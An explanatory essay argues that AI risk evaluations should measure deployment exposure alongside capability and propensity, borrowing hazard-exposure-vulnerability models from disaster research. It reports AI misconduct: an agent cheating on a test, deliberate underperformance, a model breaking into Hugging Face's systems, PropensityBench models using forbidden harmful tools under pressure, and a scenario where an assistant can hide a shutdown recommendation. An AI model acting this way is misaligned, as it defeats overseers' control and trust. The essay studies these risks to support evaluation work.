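# Measuring deployment exposure alongside model propensity in AI risk assessment

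## What AI risk evaluations measure and what exposure would add

An AI risk evaluation tests how an AI model could cause harm. Developers run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release, and government institutes and outside research groups run some of their own. The models are general-purpose, mainly the large language models behind chatbots. Many now also work as agents, taking actions through software tools over many steps instead of only answering questions.

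Most evaluations measure either what a model can do (its capability) or what it tends to do (its propensity). Critics object that harm also depends on where the model is deployed. An agent that can move money poses different risks from one that can only write text, even if the same model runs both, and a flaw that shows up once in a million conversations matters more when there are many millions of conversations. The critics call this exposure, the extent to which a hazard (a source of possible harm) can affect people, property and systems. They take the term from disaster research, which distinguishes exposure from both the hazard, such as a flood, and the vulnerability of whatever it hits. Labour economists use "AI exposure" differently. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026), for example, estimates roughly what share of a job's working time goes to tasks that would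 take at most half as long with AI, at equal quality.

### Two kinds of test

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, describes a capability evaluation as a test of what a model can do when evaluators push it to its limit. Evaluators may write software that lets the model use tools, prompt it to work in steps, draw many answers and keep the best, or retrain it on examples of the task. They want an upper bound on the model's abilities. If the model fails with all that help, it will probably also fail for a criminal who can give it less.

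For example, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) compares three tests of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in open-source software. The cheapest, HonestCyberEval, gives the model the segments of code where testers have planted a flaw and allows repeated attempts. Real attackers aren't told where to look, so a model that fails this test is unlikely to manage a real attack, but passing is only weak evidence that a model could. The most expensive, CyberGym, requires the model to both find and exploit flaws, and uses a larger and more varied set of them.

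A propensity evaluation measures what a model does by default when it could act in several ways. Grey and Segerie give the example of a chatbot that usually declines politely when someone asks for hateful or dangerous text. People can still get the text by "jailbreaking" the chatbot, which means wording a request to get around its safety training. The training therefore changed the model's tendency to produce the text but left the ability in place. To measure that tendency, an evaluator can send many such requests and count how often the model complies.

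In practice, capability and propensity are hard to measure separately. If a new model gives more truthful answers than the old one, it may have become more honest, or it may just know more. A model's behavior can also hide what it is able to do. In one run of a test of AI research skills, an agent that used OpenAI's o1 model cheated instead of solving the problem. That run showed evaluators something about how the agent behaves, but not whether it could have done the work.

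More serious problems affect the accuracy of the tests. A test can prove that a model has an ability but can never quite prove that it lacks one, and a model may underperform on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes good behaviour in a test harder to interpret. The argument for measuring exposure would still hold if every test worked perfectly.

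### How developers use the results

Developers use evaluation results in their frontier safety frameworks. A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most advanced models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had published such a policy by December 2025, and nine of them used capability thresholds.

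A capability threshold is a level of ability at which the developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Bengio and colleagues describe the logic as "if-then". For example, if a model can give novices meaningful help with making and using a biological weapon, then the developer tightens security and deployment controls and monitors use in real time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of threshold, "High" and "Critical". When a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not deploy it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches "Critical" must have safeguards even during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

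In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the stricter grade, Critical cybersecurity capability, for Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems and write working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and set up monitoring for risky actions in all its agentic uses. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that the model met the threshold.

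By then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023. A different unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download.

Two details of the Astra case are relevant to exposure. First, OpenAI claimed in September that the model could do these things "with the right tools and access". Capability claims should be conditional in this way, leaving open whether any running copy of the model has that access. Second, once OpenAI had reason to worry, much of its response involved changing the model's surroundings, including its network, tools and monitors. Developers therefore already manage risk partly by changing exposure, but they do so as a remedy, after measuring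 something else has given them cause for concern.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) goes a little further, in that access and reliance help determine whether a system crosses one of its thresholds. The table of thresholds has the heading "Capability or usage threshold", and one row covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets, provided they also have a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge.

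### Why neither test yields the risk

Bengio and colleagues define risk as "the combination of the probability and severity of a harm". The US standards agency NIST has nearly the same definition, and *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for estimating AI risk continuously, builds on it by equating AI risk with expected harm. To calculate expected harm, one lists the harmful events that might happen, multiplies the probability of each by its severity, and adds up the results:

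expected harm = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

Suppose a system has a 1% chance each year of causing a $1 million loss and a 10% chance of causing a $50,000 loss. Its expected harm is $10,000 plus $5,000, or $15,000 a year. (Some developers add further factors. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one framework that scores each hazard from 1 to 64 and counts how easily people could detect or control the event as well as its likelihood and severity.)

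A capability evaluation shows that a harmful event is possible when the model gets all reasonable help. This helps estimate how bad the harm could be, but not how likely it is, which also depends on how many people try to misuse the model, what resources they have, and how often the model would do the harmful thing unprompted. A propensity evaluation does measure a rate, but only per opportunity and under test conditions. If a model deletes a file its user wanted to keep once in every thousand tasks, that is a nuisance for a student who gives it ten tasks a week in a scratch folder. The same error rate is a more serious problem for a hospital that has the model work on patient records all day.

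Even with results for both capability and behaviour, evaluators still have to decide how much weight to give each. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) describes a public tool that grades models in four categories of risk, using benchmark tests (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring). Users can move a slider to choose how much capability counts in the grade alongside behaviour, and moving it can substantially change the models' ranking. More benchmarks probably could not settle the right weight, because it depends on what people will use the models for and what happens when something goes wrong.

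According to *CENTRY*, risk depends on context as well as on the model, so the same system can carry different levels of risk in different settings, and the same behaviour can harm some users more than others. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) locates the risk in the use of a system for a particular decision. It proposes examining how much weight the AI's output has next to other evidence, such as clinical studies or expert judgment, and what follows if the decision is wrong. For example, the same model could suggest a dose for a doctor to check in one clinic and set the dose on its own in another.

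Bengio and colleagues also argue that test conditions differ from real use to varying degrees, and that evaluations miss the risks that arise when people use a model in new fields or for new tasks. Computer Weekly quotes them as calling this an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world.

### A badly behaved model and a well-behaved one

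The disagreement is easier to see by asking which of two hypothetical models with equal capabilities is riskier. In tests, the first lies, ignores instructions and covers up its mistakes far more often than most models do. It runs on one laboratory's server without any tools, and its only users are a few dozen researchers who know how it behaves. The second behaves so well that testers had to search hard to find a bad run. It has write access to a payments company's systems, so it can create and alter transfers, and millions of customers use it.

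The first model has the more harmful propensities, and the two are equal in capability. By the definition of risk, the second may still be riskier overall, because it has far more occasions to go wrong and more depends on each. But its failures may be rare enough to offset this, or the company may be able to reverse a bad transfer within the hour. The first model may also not stay isolated, since someone could copy it and connect the copy to the internet. Even with a few dozen users, it could pose a serious risk if one of them wants to build a weapon and the model is able to help.

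Behaviour aside, the two models differ in exposure, which has three parts. Affordances are the tools, permissions, resources and freedom from oversight that a deployed system has. The payments assistant has write access, while the laboratory model has almost no affordances. Evaluators already work with affordances in their tests. Grey and Segerie suggest varying them from minimal to maximal to get a fuller picture of how a model behaves. Reach is a model's number of users, running copies and runs. A free chatbot without tools may have enormous reach and few affordances, while a single agent that adjusts a power grid's settings has little reach but extensive affordances.

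Coupling is how closely other systems depend on an AI system and are therefore affected when it fails. If employers pay wages through the payments company, a failure there can leave workers who have never heard of the assistant short of rent. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem on a larger scale. Applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields depend on a small number of models, and a fault in one can affect every application that uses it.

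### What to do about exposure

Some would assess exposure separately. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), for example, recommends reviewing the deployment context, possible cascading failures across connected systems, and the AI system's affordances and permissions. Mougan and colleagues would build the deployment setting into the test, because they argue that an evaluation must account for access conditions and platform integration to give meaningful information about risk. Others would assess only properties of the model, as most capability thresholds do, because an ability is easier to define than a deployment and stays with the model across deployments.

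The positions partly overlap. Mougan and colleagues also suggest that when nobody has yet estimated a model's risk, regulators could use its number of potential users, its integration with other systems and whether it is open-source as early signs of how demanding a test to require. This roughly measures exposure, although its purpose is to choose a test of the model.

To measure the payments assistant's exposure separately, a company would record which accounts the assistant can write to and how many transfers it makes, alongside its test scores. To build the setting into the test, the company would run the assistant in a replica of the payment system with the same permissions and checks. Evaluators who kept to model properties would ask what the model could do with full access to such a system, and would set the safeguards accordingly. If capability were their only measure, they would have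 to treat the laboratory model the same way, since the two are equally able. Whether that is wasteful or prudent depends a good deal on how quickly a model's exposure can grow after testing.

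## How disaster research divides risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability

The same storm can kill thousands of people in one country and almost nobody in the next. Wind speed explains only part of the difference, so disaster researchers also look at what lies in the storm's path and how easily the storm damages it.

### The UN definitions

In its glossary, the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society and the economy, or degrade the environment. Because the definition includes human activity, a chemical leak can be a hazard just as a cyclone can.

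UNDRR's *Exposure* (2017) defines exposure as the situation of people, housing, infrastructure, production capacities and other tangible assets in hazard-prone areas. The simplest way to measure it is to count the people or buildings there. UNDRR's *Vulnerability* (2017) defines vulnerability as the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make a person, community, asset or system more susceptible to a hazard's impacts. A mud-brick house and a concrete house on the same riverbank are equally exposed to flooding, but the mud-brick house is more vulnerable. Coping capacity is the ability of people, organisations and systems to manage a disaster with the skills and resources they have, such as rescue boats or household savings.

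The word "propensity" can mislead readers who come from AI evaluation. The World Bank's *Summary* of its method for counting people at high risk from climate hazards defines vulnerability as people's "propensity or predisposition" to suffer harm. In AI evaluation, propensity describes the hazard rather than the people exposed to it.

In 2015, UN member states adopted the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, a legally non-binding agreement that runs until 2030. They agreed to base their disaster policies on an understanding of risk in all its dimensions, which UNDRR's *Disaster risk information* (2017) lists as hazards, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. They also agreed to prevent new risks, reduce existing ones and prepare for the disasters that still happen. The framework has seven global targets, including fewer deaths and smaller economic losses. An expert working group considered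 the indicators for these targets and the terminology, according to its report to the UN General Assembly. Deaths and losses can stay low for years through luck, so a state that tracked only those would learn little about how much harm the next flood could do.

### A flood, one factor at a time

Suppose a town has 1,000 houses on a floodplain, each worth $200,000. Every year there is a 1% chance of a flood that reaches all of them, and a flooded house loses 40% of its value. The expected loss is the chance of the flood, times the value in its path, times the share of that value lost:

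0.01 × (1,000 × $200,000) × 0.40 = $800,000 a year

The 1% describes the hazard, the houses and their value are the exposure, and the 40% is the vulnerability. (A real assessment would repeat the sum for floods of different depths and add up the results.) The town can act on any of the factors:

| Measure | Yearly chance of flood | Houses in its path | Share of value lost | Expected loss per year |
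|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1,000 | 40% | $800,000 |
| Build a reservoir upstream | 0.5% | 1,000 | 40% | $400,000 |
| Buy and demolish 250 houses | 1% | 750 | 40% | $600,000 |
| Raise wiring and fit flood doors | 1% | 1,000 | 25% | $500,000 |
| All three | 0.5% | 750 | 25% | $187,500 |

On their own, the measures save $400,000, $200,000 and $300,000, a total greater than the loss the town faced. Together they save $612,500, because each one reduces only the loss that the others leave. A 10% cut in any single factor saves the same $80,000, so the town should start with the cheapest cut. If it studied only the river, it might not learn that flood doors save the most per dollar.

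The factors can also affect one another. If the reservoir makes the floodplain look safe, builders may put up another 1,000 houses. The expected loss would then return to $800,000 a year, but a single flood would cost $160 million instead of $80 million. Flood researchers call this the levee effect.

This calculation has no separate factor for coping capacity. Pumping water out quickly might reduce the share of value lost. Insurance would not reduce that share, but it may determine whether a family can afford to rebuild.

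### Turning the definitions into country scores

To compare whole countries across many hazards, researchers use composite indices, which combine dozens of statistics into one score. The INFORM Risk Index covers humanitarian crises that could overwhelm a country's ability to respond. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre leads the science, and the UN Development Programme has coordinated the partnership behind the index since January 2026, according to INFORM. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek (2024), in *JRC Statistical Audit of the INFORM Risk index*, counted 74 indicators for 191 countries. They include the number of people exposed to river floods and cyclones, the likelihood of violent conflict, poverty, the number of people uprooted from their homes, adult literacy and internet use. INFORM groups the indicators into three dimensions, each scored from 0 to 10, and takes the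 cube root of their product:

risk = ∛(hazard and exposure × vulnerability × lack of coping capacity)

The WorldRiskIndex covers 193 countries and only natural hazards and the effects of climate change. Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft, an alliance of German aid organisations, publishes it with Ruhr University Bochum. Atwii, Sandvik and colleagues (2022), in *WorldRiskReport 2022*, introduced the current model, which uses 100 indicators. For exposure, it takes the number and share of people in the path of earthquakes, tsunamis, coastal and river floods, cyclones, droughts and rising seas, mostly at several levels of intensity. For vulnerability, it combines susceptibility (undernourishment, for example) with a lack of coping capacity (too few hospital beds) and a lack of capacity to adapt over the long term (low spending on education and research). The final formula is short:

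risk = √(exposure × vulnerability)

The Philippines ranked first in Welthungerhilfe's *WorldRiskReport 2025* (2025) with a score of 46.56. This is the square root of the product of the country's exposure (39.99) and vulnerability (54.2), as listed in Metrobank Wealth Insights' *PHL still most disaster-prone nation*.

Neither INFORM nor the WorldRiskIndex scores exposure separately from the hazard. INFORM combines the two because even the most severe hazard poses no risk where nobody is physically exposed to it, and the WorldRiskIndex includes the frequency and intensity of events in its exposure score. The two are separate in the underlying data, where researchers lay a map of likely floods over a map of where people live.

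### Why the indices multiply

Both formulas are geometric means. The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, whereas the ordinary (arithmetic) mean is half their sum. The results differ most when one number is close to zero. A country with an exposure of 1 and a vulnerability of 81, each out of 100, has a geometric mean of 9 and an arithmetic mean of 41. If its exposure falls to 0, the geometric mean is 0, but the arithmetic mean is still 40.5, a substantial risk score even though no hazard can hit the country. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek explain that with an arithmetic mean, a high score on one element can fully make up for a low score on another.

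The WorldRiskIndex has always multiplied exposure by vulnerability, but until 2022 it calculated vulnerability with an arithmetic mean, as the formula in the University of Stuttgart's *WorldRiskIndex* shows. According to Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft's *The WorldRiskReport*, switching to geometric means throughout reduced the distortion from extreme values. Atwii and colleagues also shift the indicator values to keep them all above zero before averaging.

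Multiplying makes sense when several conditions must all hold before anyone comes to harm. It works badly for alternatives. A country that scores 9 out of 10 for natural hazards and 1 for conflict clearly has a serious hazard problem, but the geometric mean of 9 and 1 is only 3. INFORM's developers avoid this by reversing the scores before they average them. The 9 becomes a 1 and the 1 becomes a 9, the geometric mean is again 3, and reversing that gives 7. (The actual result is a little lower, because the developers also add a constant to keep out zeros.)

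Halving the number of houses in the flood town halves the expected loss. Because both indices take roots, halving a country's exposure lowers its WorldRiskIndex score by only 29%, and halving one of INFORM's dimensions lowers the INFORM score by 21%. The scores therefore rank countries but do not estimate losses, and the Philippines' WorldRiskIndex score of 46.56 is not a probability.

### How much the scores depend on what one counts

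Vanuatu regularly ranked first in the old WorldRiskIndex, which measured exposure only as the share of a population exposed to each hazard. Atwii and colleagues report that rising seas threaten about 26% of Vanuatu's people, or just under 65,000. In China the share is 0.56%, but that is almost eight million people. The revised index uses both the share and the number, and many island states dropped from the top of the ranking. The United States moved from low to very high risk after the revision, with no change to its coasts. Anyone measuring an AI system's exposure faces the same choice between the share and the number of users a fault affects.

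Two careful indices can also rate the same country's risk very differently. The Philippines leads the WorldRiskIndex but ranks 46th in the 2026 INFORM index, with a "medium" risk of 5.3 out of 10, according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines lands 46th in crisis preparedness rankings* (2026). INFORM includes conflict, which explains some of the gap. Indices of this kind also differ more on exposure to hazards than on vulnerability, which is a little surprising because exposure seems easier to count.

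The separate factors are often more informative than the total. In INFORM's *Results and data*, global risk rose between the 2016 and 2025 editions even though coping capacity improved, because exposure and vulnerability rose by more. A government that saw only the total might conclude that its spending on institutions and infrastructure had achieved nothing. Lagüera González and Smallenbroek found that many of INFORM's hazard and exposure indicators correlate only weakly with the final score, so it is hard to tell from a country's score which hazards it faces.

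Japan and the United States are about as exposed to storms as many countries in the Global South but have only a fraction of the risk, according to APA-OTS's *WeltRisikoBericht 2026* (2026), a press release for the latest WorldRiskReport. The release attributes the difference to early warning, building standards and stable institutions. That explanation is plausible, but the scores can't prove it because the formula already assumes that low vulnerability reduces risk. Proving it would require comparing deaths and damage in storms of similar strength.

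### How the division entered writing on AI and catastrophe

In *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018), the legal scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas applied this division to threats to humanity's survival. They argued that researchers in that field concentrate on hazards, such as a supervolcano, a nuclear war or a misaligned AI, and neglect the vulnerabilities and exposures that let a hazard do damage. In their view, this focus on hazards rules out useful policies too early. Nobody can stop a supervolcano, for example, but governments could store grain and spread food production across more regions. They also thought it led researchers to miss the "boring" apocalypses of the title, in which several lesser problems combine with weaknesses in how a society works.

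Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, brought the division into a guide for AI safety researchers. Unlike the UN definition of exposure, theirs does not mention places, so it can cover software that a faulty AI agent could reach from anywhere. Their equation is

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

"Hazard" in this equation means how severe and how common the hazard is, and the multiplication sign "merely indicates interaction". Unlike the flood town's calculation, the equation cannot be used to calculate a loss in dollars, although other writers on AI risk have since tried to make such formulas numerical. It instead shows where one can intervene. For instance, a company worried that an outside supplier might leak its data can choose a more trustworthy one (less hazard), keep the supplier out of rooms that hold sensitive data (less exposure), or encrypt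 the data (less vulnerability).

Hendrycks and Mazeika sort AI safety research in the same way. Alignment research makes hazards from the model itself rarer and less severe, robustness research reduces vulnerability, and monitoring reduces exposure. Monitoring fits there if exposure includes how much an AI system operates without oversight, but it does not change how many people use the system or what depends on it.

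Liu, Lauta and Maas also offer a longer version of the equation, which divides the result by the ability to cope. They write that if people lost control of a powerful AI system, that ability might be zero and the risk limitless. Taken literally, the division makes even a trivial hazard infinitely risky wherever nobody can cope. INFORM avoids this problem by multiplying by a *lack* of coping capacity, which cannot exceed 10. The extreme case still limits their argument, because if a hazard would reach everyone and leave nobody able to recover, exposure and vulnerability are already at their maximum and only the hazard can be reduced.

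### What carries over to AI

Most AI systems are some way from that extreme, and the separate ways of reducing disaster risk apply well to them. The developer of the payments assistant described earlier could reduce the hazard by retraining the model to make fewer bad transfers. The payments company could reduce exposure by limiting the accounts the assistant can write to, and reduce vulnerability by holding large transfers for an hour so that customers have time to cancel them. Retraining may not be the cheapest of these measures.

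Hazard and exposure can also be measured separately for AI, as they are for floods. A hydrologist can estimate how often a river floods while census takers count the houses beside it, and neither needs the other's data. Similarly, an evaluator can test how often a model misbehaves while the payments company counts accounts and transfers. However, the two results must apply to the same situation before anyone multiplies them. The count of houses has to cover the area the 1% flood would reach, and the model's rate of misbehavior has to come from tasks like those it will do at the company. Researchers have also proposed vulnerability indicators for AI.

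The levee effect probably has a counterpart in AI deployment. If a new model makes half as many mistakes, the company may trust it with twice as many transfers, or with larger ones. The company's expected loss would then be the same as before, and its worst possible loss might be larger.

The comparison is weakest on the hazard itself. Bündnis Entwicklung Hilft points out that countries can't directly prevent extreme natural events, so it recommends fighting poverty, strengthening health care and preparing for disasters. AI developers can test a model, retrain it or decide not to release it. Disaster researchers therefore emphasize exposure and vulnerability partly because they lack options that AI regulators have. However, UNISDR (2015), the same UN office under its earlier name, avoids the term "natural hazard" because cities, environmental damage and climate change all affect floods and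 droughts. And once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), others can copy and run the model, and the developer can no longer withdraw it. Unlike a flood, an AI agent might also expand what it can affect by obtaining access that nobody meant to give it.

Floods also have a long record. The 1% in the example would come from decades of measurements at river gauges, and the WorldRiskIndex uses models of events that recur only once in 2,500 years. Climate change makes old records less reliable, but rivers still change far more slowly than AI. Developers replace their models within months, and each new model may behave differently. The most severe harms have never happened, so there are no cases to count. A company can count its assistant's accounts and transfers today, which is a good reason to do so. But if its estimate of the hazard is wrong by a factor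 of 100, the expected loss will be wrong by the same factor, however carefully it counted the accounts.

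## Propensity, and why it depends on the setting in which it is tested

In the flood example, a single number, a 1% chance each year, described the hazard. The closest equivalent for an AI system is its propensity for some harmful behaviour. A single number rarely describes propensity well, because the same model can behave differently when its instructions, its tools or the people around it change.

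### Propensity as a function of conditions

Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, define a propensity as a kind of disposition, a property that consists in what would happen under certain conditions. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would probably break if something hit it hard enough. To measure its fragility, one applies more and more force and records how the chance of breaking rises. They write a disposition as

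p(v | π, θ)

Propensity is the probability of a behaviour v, given the conditions π and the system's own properties θ. The evaluator keeps the system fixed, varies the conditions and records how the probability changes. For the payments assistant, v could be making a transfer the customer did not approve. The conditions could include how urgently a manager asks for the transfer and whether the assistant is told in its instructions that someone reviews its actions.

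A capability has the same form, but different conditions matter. Success at arithmetic depends on how hard the problem is, for example on the number of digits. A propensity depends on incentives, such as the user's reasons for a request or signs that someone is watching. (The line isn't always sharp, since a tight deadline can make a task harder and a shortcut more tempting.)

An average score doesn't show how behaviour varies with conditions. Suppose a test gives two models 1,000 tasks each, and in half of them a manager demands a quick result. Model A takes a forbidden shortcut in 5% of tasks, whether or not the manager is in a hurry. Model B takes it in 10% of the hurried tasks and none of the others. Both models score 5%, but a company whose managers rarely rush the system should prefer B, and one whose managers always do should prefer A.

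Voudouris and colleagues compare benchmark averages to measuring the temperature of tea by dipping eight objects into it, including a piece of chocolate and two people's hands, and counting how many react. If five react, the tea scores 62.5%. Hotter tea tends to score higher, but the score also depends on which objects are used and cannot be converted into degrees. They also criticise red-teaming, in which testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave. Red-teaming shows that a failure is possible, but not whether it needs a contrived prompt or would also occur in ordinary use.

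Voudouris and colleagues instead propose four steps. Evaluators first state which system they are measuring, because a model behind a content filter has different dispositions from the model alone, just as a glass in a padded box is less likely to break than a bare one. They then list the conditions they expect to matter, define a scale for each before testing, and measure the behaviour across that scale. The conditions are hard to choose. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge that no mature theory identifies, for example, the conditions that lead an AI system to deceive, and evaluators can't vary a condition they haven't thought of.

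### What PropensityBench did

In *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) varied one broad condition, the pressure on a model to finish its task. They wrote 979 scenarios with the help of language models, and human reviewers removed incoherent ones. Each scenario gives the model a job in a simulated workplace, a task and a set of tools. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes a model copying itself or acquiring resources without permission.

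Two of the tools can complete the task, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful one by name and describe the damage it would do. Because both achieve the same result, the choice between them should reflect the model's inclination more than its skill. The tools are simulated, so choosing the harmful one does no real damage.

However, each time the model calls the safe tool correctly, the tool returns an error with a note that the fault is in the system behind it, not in the call. The model can then try again, give up or use the harmful tool.

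A run has up to 13 rounds of at most 12 turns each, for a maximum of 156 turns. The first round has no pressure, and each later round starts with a message more intense than the last. All the messages in a run apply the same kind of pressure, which can be a deadline, financial losses, scarce resources, a threat to replace or restrict the model, an offer of more power, or weaker oversight. They range from automated notices to messages from top executives. A run ends when the model uses the harmful tool or the last round ends. With six kinds of pressure for each scenario, there are 5,874 runs.

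The score is the share of runs in which the model used the harmful tool at any point. Sehwag and colleagues calculate it for each of the four areas and take the mean:

score = ¼ × (h₁/n₁ + h₂/n₂ + h₃/n₃ + h₄/n₄)

Here n is the number of runs in an area and h is the number in which the model used the harmful tool. The researchers also repeated the test with harmless-sounding tool names. For example, "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" became "enable_direct_log_access_mode", while the tool's function and the warnings about it stayed the same. These are the results for six of the twelve models:

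| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

The score for o3 ranges from 2.2% to 40.3% depending on the test setting. The models' ranking also changes, with Gemini 2.0 Flash having the third-lowest score of the twelve without pressure and the second-highest with it. Scores can also vary with the subject of the task. With pressure and the original tool names, o4-mini used the harmful tool in 4.3% of biosecurity runs and 31.3% of cybersecurity runs. Asking the models about the rules would have revealed little of this variation, because on average they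 answered more than 99% of the time that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool.

### What the scores can and cannot support

The effect of pressure is less clear than it appears in the table, because the runs with pressure also gave the models more chances to fail. The first column covers one round and the second covers all 13. GPT-4o used the harmful tool in 4.7% of first rounds. If that chance stayed the same in every round, without any effect from pressure, its score after 13 rounds would be about 46.5%, close to the 46.1% it received. The same calculation gives 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, far below its score of 77.8%, so repetition alone probably doesn't explain that result. The calculation is rough because rounds in the same run aren't independent. Sehwag and colleagues found that some models made most of their harmful calls immediately after a pressure message, but a neutral reminder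 might have had a similar effect. A fairer comparison would use runs with the same number of messages but no pressure.

The result for tool names doesn't have this problem, since both versions followed the same protocol. It is therefore better evidence that a small change in the setting can greatly change a model's behaviour.

These percentages apply when the safe tool is broken and the people in charge keep insisting. They don't estimate how often a model would misbehave in ordinary work, where the safe tool usually functions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may respond differently.

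To find out which conditions matter, evaluators have to vary them independently. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, did this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. They built 11 simulated environments in which a model could do something people would disapprove of. In one, an assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can hide one that recommends shutting the assistant down. They combined 12 conditions at random, tested 23 models, collected more than 600,000 samples and fitted the equation

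p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂))

The term b sets a base rate for each model and environment, and each c is how much one condition raises or lowers it. The equation uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A condition that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%.

Four conditions had the largest effects on how often the AI misbehaved. One was a conflict between its goals and those of the people around it. The other three were instructions to pursue a particular goal, to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and either to act independently or to check with someone first. A company that deploys a model writes many of its instructions, so it can change how often the model misbehaves without retraining it.

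The study provides much less information about the rate itself. In the first versions of the tests, the models typically never misbehaved, so the researchers changed the tests until they did. This can make comparisons between conditions misleading. If researchers adjust a scenario that contains a threat until the model misbehaves, removing the threat will probably lower the rate even if the threat didn't matter, because they adjusted the scenario with the threat in place. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by trying out their changes on random combinations of conditions, but they still report relative effects instead of absolute rates. A company needs the absolute rate to calculate expected harm. A condition that doubles the odds of failure is serious if the system fails once in 50 tasks, but perhaps minor if it fails once in 50 million.

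### From model scores to deployed systems

Instructions are only part of what changes when a company deploys a model. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, write the behaviour of a deployed system as

B = f(M, S, C)

M is the model. S is the scaffolding around it, meaning its instructions, memory, search, tools and user interface. C is the context, including the users, the tasks and the oversight. They give the example of two clinical systems that run the same model. The first passes a question about a drug interaction straight to the model. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems will give different answers, and testing the model alone could not predict which system gives which answer. This follows logically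 if scaffolding and context affect behaviour at all, but how much they affect it has to be measured.

Vishwarupe and colleagues sort evidence into four levels and argue that a claim about one level needs evidence from that level. Model-level evidence concerns the properties that training gives a model. Response-level evidence concerns its answers to fixed inputs. Interaction-level evidence comes from longer exchanges and includes whether the model asks for clarification when a request is unclear. Deployment-level evidence concerns the whole system at work in an organisation, including the organisation's policies and supervision.

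They then examined what existing benchmarks measure. Two trained coders scored ten influential benchmarks, and an eleventh that tests AI graders, on whether they measure eight things:

- clarifying vague requests
- letting users steer how the model reaches an answer
- helping users check the answer
- remembering earlier turns
- keeping a shared understanding with the user
- sharing the work of correcting misunderstandings
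- adapting to the individual user
- working within a realistic workflow

The coders scored each benchmark 0, 1 or 2 on each item, with 2 meaning that it measures the item explicitly. All eleven scored 0 for helping users check answers. Only τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while following a business's policies, scored above 0 for steering, with a 1. The researchers then added five more benchmarks and found the same two gaps. The coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.87 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

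WildBench draws on more than a million real conversations with chatbots, but it scores one response at a time. More benchmarks of this kind would therefore add little evidence about longer interactions, even though their data is realistic.

Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a different list of items would have revealed different gaps. Most of their eight items also concern how well a system works with its users, which is only indirectly related to how likely it is to harm someone. An audit of benchmarks also cannot show that the missing measurements would have changed anyone's conclusions.

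Their experiment gives some evidence that they might. The researchers gave three models 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. The first set was for a plain chatbot. The other three told the model to ask for missing information first, to propose a plan for the user to confirm, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. The coders did not know which instructions the model had received for each transcript.

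The instructions to support checking raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for helping users check answers from 0.42 to the maximum of 2. GPT-4o scored 0.33 under all four sets of instructions. Llama 4 Scout's score changed little and was highest as a plain chatbot. A company that has tested its safeguards with one model therefore can't assume they will work with the next, and has to test them with each model it uses.

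The result also conflicts with Vishwarupe and colleagues' proposed rule that evidence from one level sets an upper bound on claims about higher levels. Claude did better with the added instructions than would be expected from its score without them, so a model's setting can improve its behaviour as well as worsen it. The experiment was small, with about 12 relevant transcripts for each combination of model and instructions, and it did not measure harm.

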